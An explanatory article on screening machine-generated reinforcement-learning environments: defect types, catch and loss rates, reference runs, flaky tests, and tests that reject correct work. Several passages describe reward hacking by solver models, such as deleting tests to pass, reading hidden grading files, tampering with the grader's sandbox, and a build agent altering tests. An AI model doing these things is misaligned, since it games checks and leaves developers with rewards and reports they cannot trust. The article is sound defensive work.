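# Automated screening of machine-generated training environments before use

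## What a machine-built training environment contains and how it can be defective

AI developers train language models partly on tasks that a program can score, and increasingly they have other models write those tasks. Many of these tasks are faulty. Automated screening uses programs and models to check the tasks for faults, then discards or repairs the faulty ones before training starts.

The model is trained by reinforcement learning. It attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, which many papers call a "verifier", gives each rollout a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a test suite, an answer key or a second model that judges the work. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The environment consists of the grader and the files, tools and sandbox in which the model works.

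In one common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the adjustment depends on how a rollout compares with other attempts at the same task. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formula for a rollout with reward *r*:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *δ*)

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two of eight rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage *A* of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training pushes the model towards whatever it did in the two successes. If all eight rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The formula uses the rewards whether or not the grader was right,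 so if the two rollouts that earned 1 had actually failed the task, they would still get +1.73.

Task quality matters a great deal, perhaps more than the training algorithm. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from the last phase of training to better data and environments. It also describes its model's ability to build training tasks as "far from perfect".

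### One task, taken apart

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, includes a small example in which the solver model, the one that attempts the task, works through typed commands in a terminal. The code repository uses Git, a program that records the history of a codebase. It has two branches, or parallel lines of changes, one adding authentication and the other logging. The instruction is to merge both into the main branch and resolve any conflicts so that both sets of changes survive. Afterwards no uncommitted changes may remain, and the project's own tests must pass under pytest, a standard test runner.

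Training requires more than an instruction. Harbor, a widely used framework for such tasks, requires a folder with a fixed place for each part. In the table below, only the instruction comes from Reflection; the other rows illustrate what a complete package could contain.

| Part | Place in the folder | Content for the merge task | Can the solver see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | instruction.md | The request to merge both branches | Yes |
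| Container | environment/Dockerfile | A recipe for an isolated Linux system with Git, Python and pytest | Yes, it works inside |
| Starting files | environment/ | The repository, with a conflict between the branches | Yes |
| Reference solution | solution/ | Commands that carry out both merges correctly | No |
| Hidden tests | tests/ | Checks on the history, the files and both features | No |

The hidden tests grade the solver's work after it has finished. In the pipeline described in *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026), a script then writes the reward, a 1 or a 0, to a file.

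A builder model can write every component listed in the table. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) split the job into stages. The builder first writes the instruction, along with a private section of exact file contents, paths and expected results. It then uses both to write a container recipe and tests for the starting state. The pipeline builds the container, runs those tests and returns any errors to the model, for up to three rounds. The builder then writes the tests for the finished state. Finally, OpenAI's o3 attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps the tasks o3 solves at least once.

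In *FACET*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the container instead. Their models write the instruction and the solution only after the container runs, and write the tests after executing the solution. The models can see the real files at each step. Pan and colleagues have one agent do the whole job inside a container and require it to run its own solution against its own tests.

### Five kinds of defect

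**The task cannot be run or solved.** Suppose the container recipe omits pytest. Reflection also prints a longer version of the merge instruction, which forbids installing packages, so no permitted series of commands could succeed and every rollout would earn 0. The fault can also come from a mismatch between a task and the machines it runs on. In *Veritas* (2026), a study of graders for agent tasks, the reference solutions of the human-made benchmark Terminal-Bench failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks. The study attributes these failures to staging in its own setup, so they are weak evidence of how many tasks were broken as written.

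**The task is already solved at the start.** Before any merge, the main branch may well have no uncommitted changes and a passing test suite. If the hidden tests check only these two conditions, a solver that does nothing scores 1. *Veritas* also reports 23 tasks in an existing benchmark that a solver can pass by doing nothing. The only remaining check for those tasks was whether the agent's messages contained the required information, and the tasks required none.

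**The grader falsely rejects.** If the hidden tests compare the merged file line by line with the reference solution's, a solver that keeps both features but orders two functions differently gets 0 for correct work. In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay that draws on Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) often traces this defect to an author who worked backwards from one answer instead of deriving the grader from the instruction.

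**The grader falsely accepts.** A solver could settle the conflict by keeping only the authentication code and deleting the tests for logging. The history would show two merges and pytest would pass, yet half the requested work would be gone. A way to earn the reward without doing the task is a shortcut, and a task on which someone has shown a shortcut to earn full reward is hackable. Some false accepts are plain accidents, as when a careless solver drops a line that no test covers. Reflection found a subset of its synthetic tasks built around "black-box" programs that the solver could simply open and reverse-engineer. Human authors leave such gaps too: Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, cites evidence that over 15% of tasks in popular terminal benchmarks are hackable. (An already-solved task is strictly an extreme false accept, but it takes a much cheaper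 check to find.)

**The task duplicates a benchmark item.** Even if the task has no other defect, training on it inflates the model's benchmark score when the benchmark contains nearly the same task, such as the same merge with the branches renamed. Reading the task alone cannot reveal the duplication, so it has to be compared with the benchmark. Removing such tasks is called decontamination.

Many cases of the first four defects come from a mismatch between instruction and grader. Reflection's two versions of the merge instruction show how this happens. The longer one requires the repository's own test file to exercise both new features, and the shorter one doesn't mention this. If the short instruction is paired with a grader that enforces the long one, a solver that did everything it was asked to do gets 0. If the long instruction is paired with a grader written for the short one, a solver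 can break a rule and still pass. For example, the long version forbids altering existing commits, but someone writing a grader from the short version would have no reason to check for that. Reflection deliberately varies the level of detail to keep its tasks diverse, which is a good reason to do it, but the variation brings this risk.

Shi and colleagues describe the same drift among the other parts. An instruction can refer to a file that nobody created, a solution can assume a different data layout, and a grader can test for a state that the task cannot produce. Pan and colleagues tell their builder to match every test to a requirement and every requirement to a test. Bercovich's essay offers a rough standard for the instruction alone. If two experts each wrote a grader from it, any solution that passed one grader should pass the other.

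### How to measure a check

A check discards some tasks and passes others, and it makes errors in both directions. Its catch rate is the share of defective tasks it discards, and its loss rate is the share of sound tasks it discards. The residual defect rate of the resulting dataset is the share of defective tasks among those that passed every check.

In a hypothetical example, a single check with a catch rate of 90% and a loss rate of 10% screens 10,000 candidate tasks, of which 4,000 are defective.

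| | Truly defective | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check discards | 3,600 | 600 | 4,200 |
| Check passes | 400 | 5,400 | 5,800 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

The residual defect rate is 400 / 5,800, or 6.9%. In general, with a starting share of defects *d*, catch rate *c* and loss rate *l*:

residual defect rate = *d*(1 − *c*) / [*d*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *d*)(1 − *l*)]

The share of defective tasks left after a check depends heavily on the share among the candidates. With a check that catches nine defects in ten, 1.2% of the surviving tasks are defective if 10% of the candidates were, and 20.6% are if 70% of the candidates were. The check multiplies the odds that a task is defective by (1 − *c*) / (1 − *l*), here one ninth, whatever the starting odds, so a pool that was mostly defective can still contain many defective tasks afterwards.

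Losing sound tasks reduces the quality of the remaining set as well as its size. If the check in the table discarded half the sound tasks instead of a tenth, the same 400 bad tasks would remain with only 3,000 sound ones, and the residual defect rate would rise to 11.8%.

Filling in such a table requires people to identify which tasks are defective. For *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of synthetic websites for training agents, researchers labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 raw environments, or about 16 in each. This count of individual defects doesn't give the share of tasks that are defective, but it suggests that few raw environments were free of defects. Few projects do this much labelling by hand. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which covers synthetic office work, states that larger human audits are still needed to establish how often its graders falsely accept or reject.

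Without such labels, a developer knows only the right-hand column. Gandhi and colleagues discarded about half of their candidates because o3 failed all 16 attempts, but some of those tasks may have been sound and too hard for o3. Reflection cut several million tasks to nearly one million, but it filtered for difficulty as well as quality, so the share it removed is not a defect rate either.

### Where the tasks come from

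The starting share of defects probably depends on who wrote what, so a figure from one kind of dataset may not hold for another.

In a fully synthesized task, such as those in *Endless Terminals*, a model writes the instruction, the files and the tests. These tasks are vulnerable because no part comes from an independent source. If the builder misunderstands a file format, the same mistake can appear in both the solution and the tests, and the solution will still pass.

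Tasks mined from real code start from a change that a programmer made to a working project. The version before the change becomes the starting point, and the change becomes the reference solution. Machines still write much of the environment. At Reflection, an agent works out how to install the project and writes the script that grades the result. The original tests were written to protect the project, so they may check details that are missing from the problem statement.

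People write some benchmarks by hand to measure models, and usually review one another's work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench as 89 hand-crafted, human-verified tasks. Many of the best measurements of checks use these benchmarks because they are small enough to study closely. A check's catch rate on such a benchmark may underestimate its catch rate on synthesized tasks, because review has already removed the crude faults and left the subtle ones. It could also overestimate that rate if builder models make errors that people do not.

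### Why nobody can read them all

Terminal-Bench contributors spent thousands of hours on hundreds of tasks, and some tasks took well over forty hours each, according to Bercovich's essay. Training pools are far larger. Pan and colleagues synthesized about 15,000 terminal tasks and reported that a rival dataset, Nemotron-Terminal, had 264,200. For *SWE-Universe* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used an agent to turn proposed code changes on GitHub into 807,693 environments. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* gathers more than 365,000 tasks from 23 collections, each with its own grading scripts and ways of failing.

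One person spending half an hour on each task would need about 200 working years to read the *SWE-Universe* collection, so developers review a sample instead. *POSEIDON* (2026) is a set of 97,659 scientific environments that models generated from code repositories. Three PhD researchers reviewed 600 of its tasks, or 0.6%.

Buying carefully made tasks does not solve the problem at this scale. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A million tasks would therefore cost $200 million to $2 billion. The interviewees consistently named robustness to shortcuts as a key mark of quality, and one founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck".

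Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, argues in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* that broken environments make a model worse, and treats an environment failure rate above 5% as a sign that the environment needs fixing before the model does. That threshold is a practitioner's rule of thumb with no experiment behind it. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a broken task that cost $200 to make can waste twelve times that amount in computing.

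## Running the reference solution and the untouched task

Running the grader twice catches many broken tasks before a developer uses any compute on training, and neither run needs a solver model. One run grades the untouched task and should return a reward of 0. The other applies the reference solution first and should return 1. A task that gives the wrong reward in either run is repaired or removed from the dataset.

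Both runs are necessary. If a container lacks the test runner, every attempt scores 0, which is the correct score for the untouched task, so only the reference run exposes the fault. Only the untouched run exposes a grader that gives 1 to anything, because the reference solution should score 1 anyway.

### Building the container

Before either run, the container has to build. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system from Baidu's Qianfan team, splits this work between two agents. One installs languages, compilers and libraries until the project builds. The other finds the command that runs the project's tests and, if only people can read the output, writes an adapter that converts it to a fixed format. Tests may still fail, but the command has to run to the end and return results that a program can read, because otherwise a missing library can look like a real bug. The system then saves the container as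 an image, starts a fresh container from it and runs the command again before accepting it.

An agent might change tests to get them running. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) guards against this with a judging model that reads the record of the agent's work. The model permits changes that help the tests run, as long as they don't alter the behaviour the tests expect or the project's own code. The pipeline then replays the run without the agent.

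Prime Intellect started all 14,600 tasks in TMax, a collection of terminal tasks, and confirmed that each one set up without errors. A check like this rules out broken images, but it doesn't show that the tasks can be solved.

### Grading both states

For a task mined from real code, the untouched run adds the hidden tests to the old version of the project. *MEnvAgent* (2026) requires the tests to fail at this point and to pass once the programmer's fix is applied. The failure must also come from the missing work. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in a game engine, requires the starting project to compile and the tests to fail on the behaviour that the task's author removed. A failure caused only by a faulty test file or a configuration error does not count.

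The reference solution should run in a fresh sandbox, because compiled files or cached packages left over from construction could make a solution work that would fail anywhere else. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn existing terminal tasks into harder ones. Their pipeline builds each environment from its initial state, runs the solution script and then runs the hidden tests on the resulting state. If the run fails in a way that looks repairable, the model gets the logs and a limited number of repair attempts. In each of fifteen rounds, between 74.5% and 81.5% of the model-written candidates passed.

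Candidates seem much more likely to pass when the model writes the solution before the instruction, so that the instruction describes something that has already run. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, an average of 74.1% of solution-first candidates passed, against 55.0% of instruction-first ones.

A successful reference run is especially valuable for hard tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 2.5% of the tasks sampled from the fifteenth round within four attempts, so the reference solution was the main evidence that most of the others could be solved. Some builders supply no reference solution, so a pipeline such as Endless Terminals has to rely on a solver's success instead.

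Ideally, the run should use the same grading path as training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a second validation of its code tasks that extracts the submitted change, applies it in a separate grading environment and enforces the resource limits used in training. A solution that passes on the builder's machine may run out of time or memory under those limits.

The reference run can also discard sound tasks. If a fix upgrades a library that the project depends on, but the container still holds the old version, the correct fix fails. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from repository histories, identifies this mismatch as a weakness of pipelines that use the same environment before and after the fix. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real GitHub issues, avoids it in some configurations by reinstalling the project after the fix.

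### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

One result for a whole test suite is a crude signal, so many pipelines compare each test before and after the reference solution. This gives two sets:

F2P = { *t* : *t* fails on the starting code and passes with the reference solution }

P2P = { *t* : *t* passes in both states }

The fail-to-pass tests check that the requested change was made, and the pass-to-pass tests check that existing behavior still works. A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, because otherwise the grader could not distinguish solved from unsolved code. A solver normally has to pass every test in both sets.

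Suppose a date function mishandles 29 February. A test for that date fails before the fix and passes after it (fail-to-pass), while tests for ordinary dates pass both before and after (pass-to-pass). A solver could satisfy the fail-to-pass test by making the function return 29 February for every input, but the pass-to-pass tests would then fail.

Sorting tests by their results does not check what behaviour they require. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the mined dataset SWE-Gym, reports three tasks with pass-to-pass tests that require the old behaviour. The reference solution passes them, presumably because it did not change that behaviour, but a solver that followed the instruction more fully could fail them.

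Tasks made of several successive changes need a further run. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) applies the programmers' changes in order and, after each one, reruns the tests for all the earlier changes. It exempts tests of behaviour that a later change deliberately redefined, since the programmers' own code would fail those.

### Repeating the runs

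A flaky test gives different results on the same code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) traces this instability to network availability, computing resources and how package managers choose versions. Repeated runs expose it, but how a pipeline handles mixed results matters as much as the number of repeats. The table below is calculated assuming independent runs. Each row represents a task on which a correct solution passes the grader with a given probability.

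| Chance that a correct solution passes one run | Task survives if any of 10 runs passes | Task survives only if 3 of 3 pass | Task survives only if 10 of 10 pass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100.0% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

Accepting a task after a single success removes the permanently broken tasks but keeps nearly all the flaky ones. In training, the task in the top row would give a reward of 0 to half of all correct rollouts. Requiring ten successes in a row removes that task but also rejects almost a tenth of tasks that work 99% of the time.

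The untouched code also needs repeated test runs. According to *MemDev-Bench*, the SWE-bench-Live pipeline runs the starting state once and the fixed state three times. A test that is unrelated to the fix and fails at random a quarter of the time has a 10.5% chance (0.25 × 0.75³) of failing the one run on the starting state and passing all three on the fixed state, in which case it would count as a fail-to-pass test. Requiring three failures on the starting state cuts that chance to 0.7%. *MemDev-Bench* applies the same repetition rule to both states.

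Some pipelines remove a cause of flakiness by storing a task's dependencies in its image, so that grading needs no network. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* lists several such pipelines, some of which build the store from the reference solution. That store has every package the reference solution needs, but it may lack one that a different correct solution needs, which could cause a false reject.

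### Hiding the grading files

During a rollout, the solver can read anything in its container, including the tests if the builder left them there. R2E-Gym shipped its grading tests in a readable folder, and Multi-SWE left its grading scripts and test changes readable. Their original designs may have allowed for this, but Prime Intellect considers it unsafe for reinforcement learning and withholds tests, expected outputs and grading scripts until the solver has finished. For SWE-Lego, scoring also restores any test file the solver has altered.

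Hiding files doesn't fully protect the grader if it later runs in the same sandbox, because the solver may have tampered with something the grader uses. Prime Intellect reports reward hacking in its own training runs and plans to move grading to a separate sandbox. Moving the files can break a grader, so it makes sense to repeat both runs afterwards.

### Breaking working code on purpose

Mined tasks depend on someone having already fixed something. Another approach is to take a working project and break it. The original code is then the reference solution and the project's existing tests are the grader, so the builder doesn't have to write either.

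*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) did this with 128 Python projects. An agent installed each project, and a person checked the installation and test commands. More than 80% of the existing tests had to pass. The pipeline then generated candidate bugs, applied each to the working code and ran the test suite. It kept a candidate if at least one previously passing test failed, and discarded any that made the test run take longer than two minutes. The newly failing tests become the fail-to-pass tests for the solver.

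This kept 50,137 of 100,074 candidates. The yield depended heavily on how the bug arose:

| Method | Candidates that broke a test |
|---|---:|
| A model inserts a bug into a function | 56.0% |
| A program makes a fixed kind of edit, such as removing a loop | 40.2% |
| A model rewrites a function without seeing the original body | 35.0% |
| A model undoes an old code change | 33.8% |
| A program combines bugs that have already broken tests | 96.9% |

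Many of the discarded candidates were harmless edits or changed code that no test covered, so the discarded half does not measure how many tasks were defective. Shuffling the methods of a Python class, whose order rarely matters, broke a test only 1.9% of the time, while swapping the two branches of a condition did so 49.4% of the time. Yields also tended to be lower in projects with less test coverage.

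The instruction is the weak part. A model writes it in the style of a GitHub bug report, using the code change, the output of the failing tests and the source of one failing test chosen at random. The median task breaks six tests, and the median task with combined bugs breaks fifteen, so the report can easily leave out behaviour that the grader checks. Yang and colleagues did not screen the reports for vagueness or giving away the answer, and they cite this as one reason not to use the tasks for evaluation.

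On 600 tasks derived from real code changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 328 successful attempts with model-written reports and 319 with the original human ones. This suggests the model-written reports are usable, but the failing tests were visible in the repository, so a solver could run them and discover whatever the report had left out. When a developer hides those tests, as Prime Intellect does for this dataset, the solver can't do this, and any mismatch between the report and the tests matters more.

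Newer work improves the bugs without changing this step. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on 13,407 real fixes, reversed so that it learns how bugs arise in practice. The method keeps the test-breaking check, and a model again writes the report from the code change and a failing test. People also judged whether each bug was trivial. The test-breaking check alone would accept trivial bugs, such as a function body replaced by a placeholder. With up to five attempts per target, the two versions of the method produced a usable task for 72.6% and 94.0% of targets.

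Four solver models fixed 17% to 37% of the tasks from the better-yielding version, compared with 70% to 97% of those in SWE-bench Verified, a human-filtered benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to harder tasks. That is plausible, but reports that don't match their tests would also lower the solve rate.

### What Prime Intellect removed

In July 2026 Prime Intellect published results from running these checks on public datasets of code tasks. It applied each reference solution in a fresh sandbox and ran it through the full scoring path. It retried failures up to ten times, ran independent second passes to find noisy tasks, and graded untouched tasks more than once. The four datasets below all draw on real code.

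| Dataset | Before | After | Removed | Reasons given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 14.8% | Failed validation; no breakdown |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1.2% | Mostly tests sensitive to network or timing, in the aiohttp and tornado libraries |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2.5% | Same method as R2E-Gym; no breakdown |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 52.5% | Failed one of two reference passes, or earned full reward with no edits |

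Across the four, the checks removed 5,615 of 33,894 tasks, or 16.6%, but the individual rates range from 1% to more than half, so the average is a poor guide. Programming languages may explain part of the difference. Multi-SWE covers seven, including C++, Java and Rust, each with its own build tools, whereas Scale-SWE contains only Python. Earlier filtering probably matters too, since the R2E-Gym tasks were already a curated subset.

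Nobody labelled the tasks by hand, so these percentages don't show what share of the defective tasks was caught or what share of all tasks was defective. Some of the removed tasks may have been sound but failed because of a problem with the image or the network, as with the staging faults in *Veritas*.

Prime Intellect cut SWE-rebench V2, another mined dataset, from 32,079 tasks to 6,275. This 80% drop may overstate the share of defective tasks, because Prime Intellect dropped entire programming languages where images were broken wholesale, which may have removed working tasks. It then made two independent reference passes and removed flaky tasks. It also edited the instructions to delete references to GitHub issues and code changes that could lead a solver to the published fix. Without a count for each step, it is unclear how many tasks the reference runs removed.

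### When every program runs but the task is still wrong

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a count for each step, and its tasks are fully synthesized. In each task, the solver trains a small machine-learning model and submits predictions for a hidden test set. The datasets have only 50 to 200 examples so that the code runs quickly. A script trains several baseline methods, rather than relying on a single reference solution, and uses their scores to set reward thresholds named after competition medals.

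| Step | Requirement | Tasks left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Specification | None | 1,200 | – |
| Data script | Runs without error within five attempts | 1,119 | 6.8% |
| Scoring script | Scores a dummy submission without error within three attempts | 1,106 | 1.2% |
| Threshold check | Thresholds are in a sensible order | 912 | 17.5% |

About two thirds of the 288 lost tasks were removed at the last step, after all their scripts had run successfully. A pipeline that checked only for crashes would have kept them.

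The threshold check is simple arithmetic. If a higher score is better, it requires

*s*(gold) > *s*(silver) > *s*(bronze) > *s*(median) and *s*(gold) > *s*(dummy)

where the dummy submission contains random predictions. If a lower score is better, the inequalities reverse. A task in which the gold threshold is easier to reach than the silver one is clearly faulty, and this rule removes it.

However, the rule compares only the gold threshold with the dummy score. Suppose that gold requires 0.68, silver requires 0.55, and random predictions score 0.60. The task passes the check, but under the reward weights that Zhou and colleagues use, a correctly formatted random submission would receive 0.9 out of 1, much like a task already solved at the start. Small test sets make this more likely because scores on them vary a lot by chance. Requiring every threshold to exceed the dummy score would prevent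 this with almost no extra work.

### What the two rewards establish

When both checks pass, the developer knows that the grader gave the right reward to two end states in one environment. The grader accepts at least one solution and gives no reward for doing nothing. The merge task from the previous section shows how much these checks leave untested.

| Merge task | Untouched | Reference | Outcome |
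|---|---:|---:|---|
| The container lacks pytest and the solver may not install it | 0 | 0 | Discard |
| The grader checks only for a clean repository and passing tests | 1 | 1 | Discard |
| The grader compares the merged file with the reference line by line | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| The grader accepts a merge that deletes the logging code and its tests | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| The grader enforces a rule that the instruction omits | 0 | 1 | Keep |
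| The task copies a benchmark item | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| The task is sound | 0 | 1 | Keep |

Running the reference solution and the untouched task gives the same two rewards for four kinds of faulty task as for the sound one. These runs don't reveal false rejects, because the reference solution passes its own tests by construction. The untouched run can detect a false accept only when the tests reward doing nothing.

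Neither run uses the instruction, so replacing it with the instruction for an unrelated task would not change either reward. Li and colleagues therefore add a separate condition that every tested requirement must be stated in the instruction or possible to work out from the files. They also audited a sample of their accepted terminal tasks to see what share of the requirements stated in the instruction the tests reflected. The median was 42% in the first round and 57% in the fifteenth. So even in the later tasks, a solver could often skip part of the work without failing a test.

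Mined tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* reports 484 incorrect patches that passed the tests, across 224 SWE-Gym tasks. Models labelled the patches and had to support each "incorrect" verdict with a script demonstrating the fault. Running the reference solution would not have shown that any of these 224 tasks accepts incorrect patches.

### Adding deliberately wrong end states

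One remedy is to give the grader wrong answers on purpose. *RoMA* (Hu, Diao et al., 2026) does this for 5,000 simulated robot tasks that a coding agent wrote using GPT-6 Astra. Each task has a success check that reads the positions and contacts of objects from the simulator. The check must return false for the starting scene, true for a constructed goal scene and false for every counterexample, meaning a scene that comes close to the goal without reaching it. If the instruction is to swap a lemon and a tomato, a counterexample might be a scene where only one of them has moved.

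The agent receives a report on these results while writing the task. In 12.9% of reports, the check rejected the agent's own goal, accepted a counterexample or accepted the starting scene. The agent revised 20.1% of the environments after such a report, so model-written graders fail even these basic tests fairly often. At acceptance, 99.9% of environments met all three conditions.

That last figure is less impressive than it sounds because only 86.1% of the environments had any counterexample, with a median of two. The other 13.9% met the third condition automatically because there was nothing to reject. The agent also wrote both the check and the counterexamples, so if it overlooked a kind of failure in one, it probably overlooked it in the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure catches major bugs but does not prove that a check is complete.

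*GameEngineBench* similarly runs its finished code test suites on deliberately incorrect implementations, with the same caution that rejecting these is little evidence that the suites would reject wrong implementations nobody thought to include. Counterexamples also cannot show that a grader is too strict. *RoMA* constructs one goal scene per task, so a check that accepts this scene and rejects every other correct arrangement of the objects would still pass.

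## Finding graders that reject correct work

A grader can accept the reference solution every time and still give 0 to other correct solutions. In tasks mined from real code, this usually happens because a programmer wrote the tests to confirm one particular fix. Those tests can require details that a solver can't know.

Some of these details are arbitrary outputs, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task to stop a date widget from crashing on very large numbers. The task's test requires the widget to return the string "0-0-0", which does not appear in the instruction.

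Some tests reject correct work because they check for things the instruction doesn't mention, such as the name of a function. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name comes from the reference solution and isn't in the instruction, so a solution that uses another name fails before the tests start. OpenAI also cites a task built from a change that fixed three bugs. The instruction describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

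Sometimes the instruction contradicts the tests, and then following the instruction guarantees failure.

### Two correct fixes, two rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, report a task from the mined training dataset SWE-rebench V2 in which the help text of a program called waagent leaves out the `-show-configuration` option. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
# Starting code
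def usage():
    print("usage: waagent [-help] [-version]")

# Fix A: return the text and let the caller print it
def usage():
    return "usage: waagent [-help] [-version] [-show-configuration]"

# Fix B: print the text, as before
def usage():
    print("usage: waagent [-help] [-version] [-show-configuration]")

# Hidden test
def test_usage():
    message = usage()
    assert "-show-configuration" in message
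```

Both fixes show the user the missing option. With fix A, `message` holds the help text and the test passes. With fix B, `usage()` prints the text but returns nothing, so the test raises an error and the reward is 0. The untouched code also scores 0, and the reference solution, which works like fix A, scores 1. The task therefore passes both runs described in the previous section.

If some rollouts return the text and others print it, training pushes the model away from printing it, although that fix is also correct.

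### Comparing the tests with the instruction

The check that needs the fewest resources is to have a model list everything the tests require and look for each item in the instruction. Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol for this, giving them the instruction and the tests but not the repository or the reference solution. For each requirement that neither the instruction nor ordinary convention specifies, the model must describe a reasonable correct fix that would violate it, or explain why there is none. It then scores the task from 1 (the tests check the behaviour described) to 4 (the tests check how the fix was written). The method flags a task only if both models score it 3 or 4.

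On tasks labelled by earlier audits, the method flagged 100 of 112 over-strict tasks (a catch rate of 89%) and 4 of 94 sound ones (a loss rate of 4%). Both figures come from clear cases, since every annotator had cleared the sound tasks and nearly every leading agent had solved them, so the method may do worse on borderline tasks. It caught 97% of the over-strict tasks in the original SWE-bench but 78% in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer coding tasks whose instructions include detailed lists of requirements.

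The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. To test the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the suspect requirements, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. When they required the model to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks, 29% of 417 failed patches passed. Any loosening lets some patches pass, including wrong ones, so the difference between the two rates is better evidence that the flags are correct than the 61% alone.

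### Proving a contradiction

A model that reads the task can only offer an opinion. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, try to prove that an instruction and its tests conflict. One agent reads the instruction and the code, without the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them. A third writes the code that connects the two, and Lean then checks the claim

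¬∃*f*. Spec(*f*) ∧ Test(*f*)

which means that no implementation *f* satisfies both the specification and the tests. If the instruction says that a function rounds 2.5 up to 3 and a test expects 2, for example, no function can do both. The proof is only as good as the translations. A manual check of 60 certificates found 52 that represented the task faithfully.

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks to contradict the instructions. The table compares SpecGuard with a majority vote of five judgments by a model that read the code and tests. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

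| Result | SpecGuard | Judging model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detects the planted conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Gives no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| Wrongly clears the task | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Flags an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judging model detects slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard, but SpecGuard clears far fewer conflicted tasks because it often gives no verdict. A developer who also discarded the tasks without a verdict would catch about 92% of the conflicts but lose about 24% of the unaltered tasks. With Claude Fable 5, the detection rate rose to 72.8%.

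Natural conflicts appear to be harder for SpecGuard to detect. Of 22 that Biyani and Dvijotham collected from GitHub, it detected nine, cleared one and gave no verdict on twelve. SpecGuard also looks only for contradictions between tests and instructions, so it would miss a test that requires "0-0-0" when the instruction leaves the return value open.

### Running other correct solutions

The most direct evidence of a false reject is a correct solution that scores 0. Liu and colleagues had an agent produce such solutions for 17,861 tasks from three mined training datasets. All the tasks had already passed the reference and untouched runs. The agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, could see the tests and the reference solution. It wrote correct fixes that differed from the reference and ran them through the grader used in training.

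The agent judged the tests over-restrictive in 3,143 tasks, or 17.6%. The rate was 8.0% in R2E-Gym, 18.1% in Scale-SWE and 23.1% in SWE-rebench V2. The grader's scores are measurements, but the agent judges whether a rejected fix was correct. It could therefore mistake a subtly wrong fix for a correct one and flag a sound task. It also misses an over-strict task if it never thinks of a correct fix that the tests reject. Liu and colleagues didn't label the tasks by hand, so the catch and loss rates are unknown.

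In another 1,233 tasks (6.9%), the tests required reasonable behaviour that the instruction left out. One instruction is to make a project-template tool keep existing files when a hook script fails, but two of the three fail-to-pass tests check a different kind of failure. A fix that followed the instruction exactly passed one test and earned 0. The agent added the missing requirement to the instruction and kept the task. It did not do this for waagent, because requiring `usage()` to return a string would make the solver copy the reference solution's design.

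### Reading failed rollouts

Solver models produce alternative solutions when they attempt a task, so a developer can also check their failed attempts for correct work that the grader rejected. A judging model reads the record of the attempt, the submitted code, the tests and the test output, and attributes the failure to the solver or to the task.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that rejected correct work in a task about listing installed applications. Under the instructions, solvers had to use an application's directory name if its normal name was unreadable. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending.

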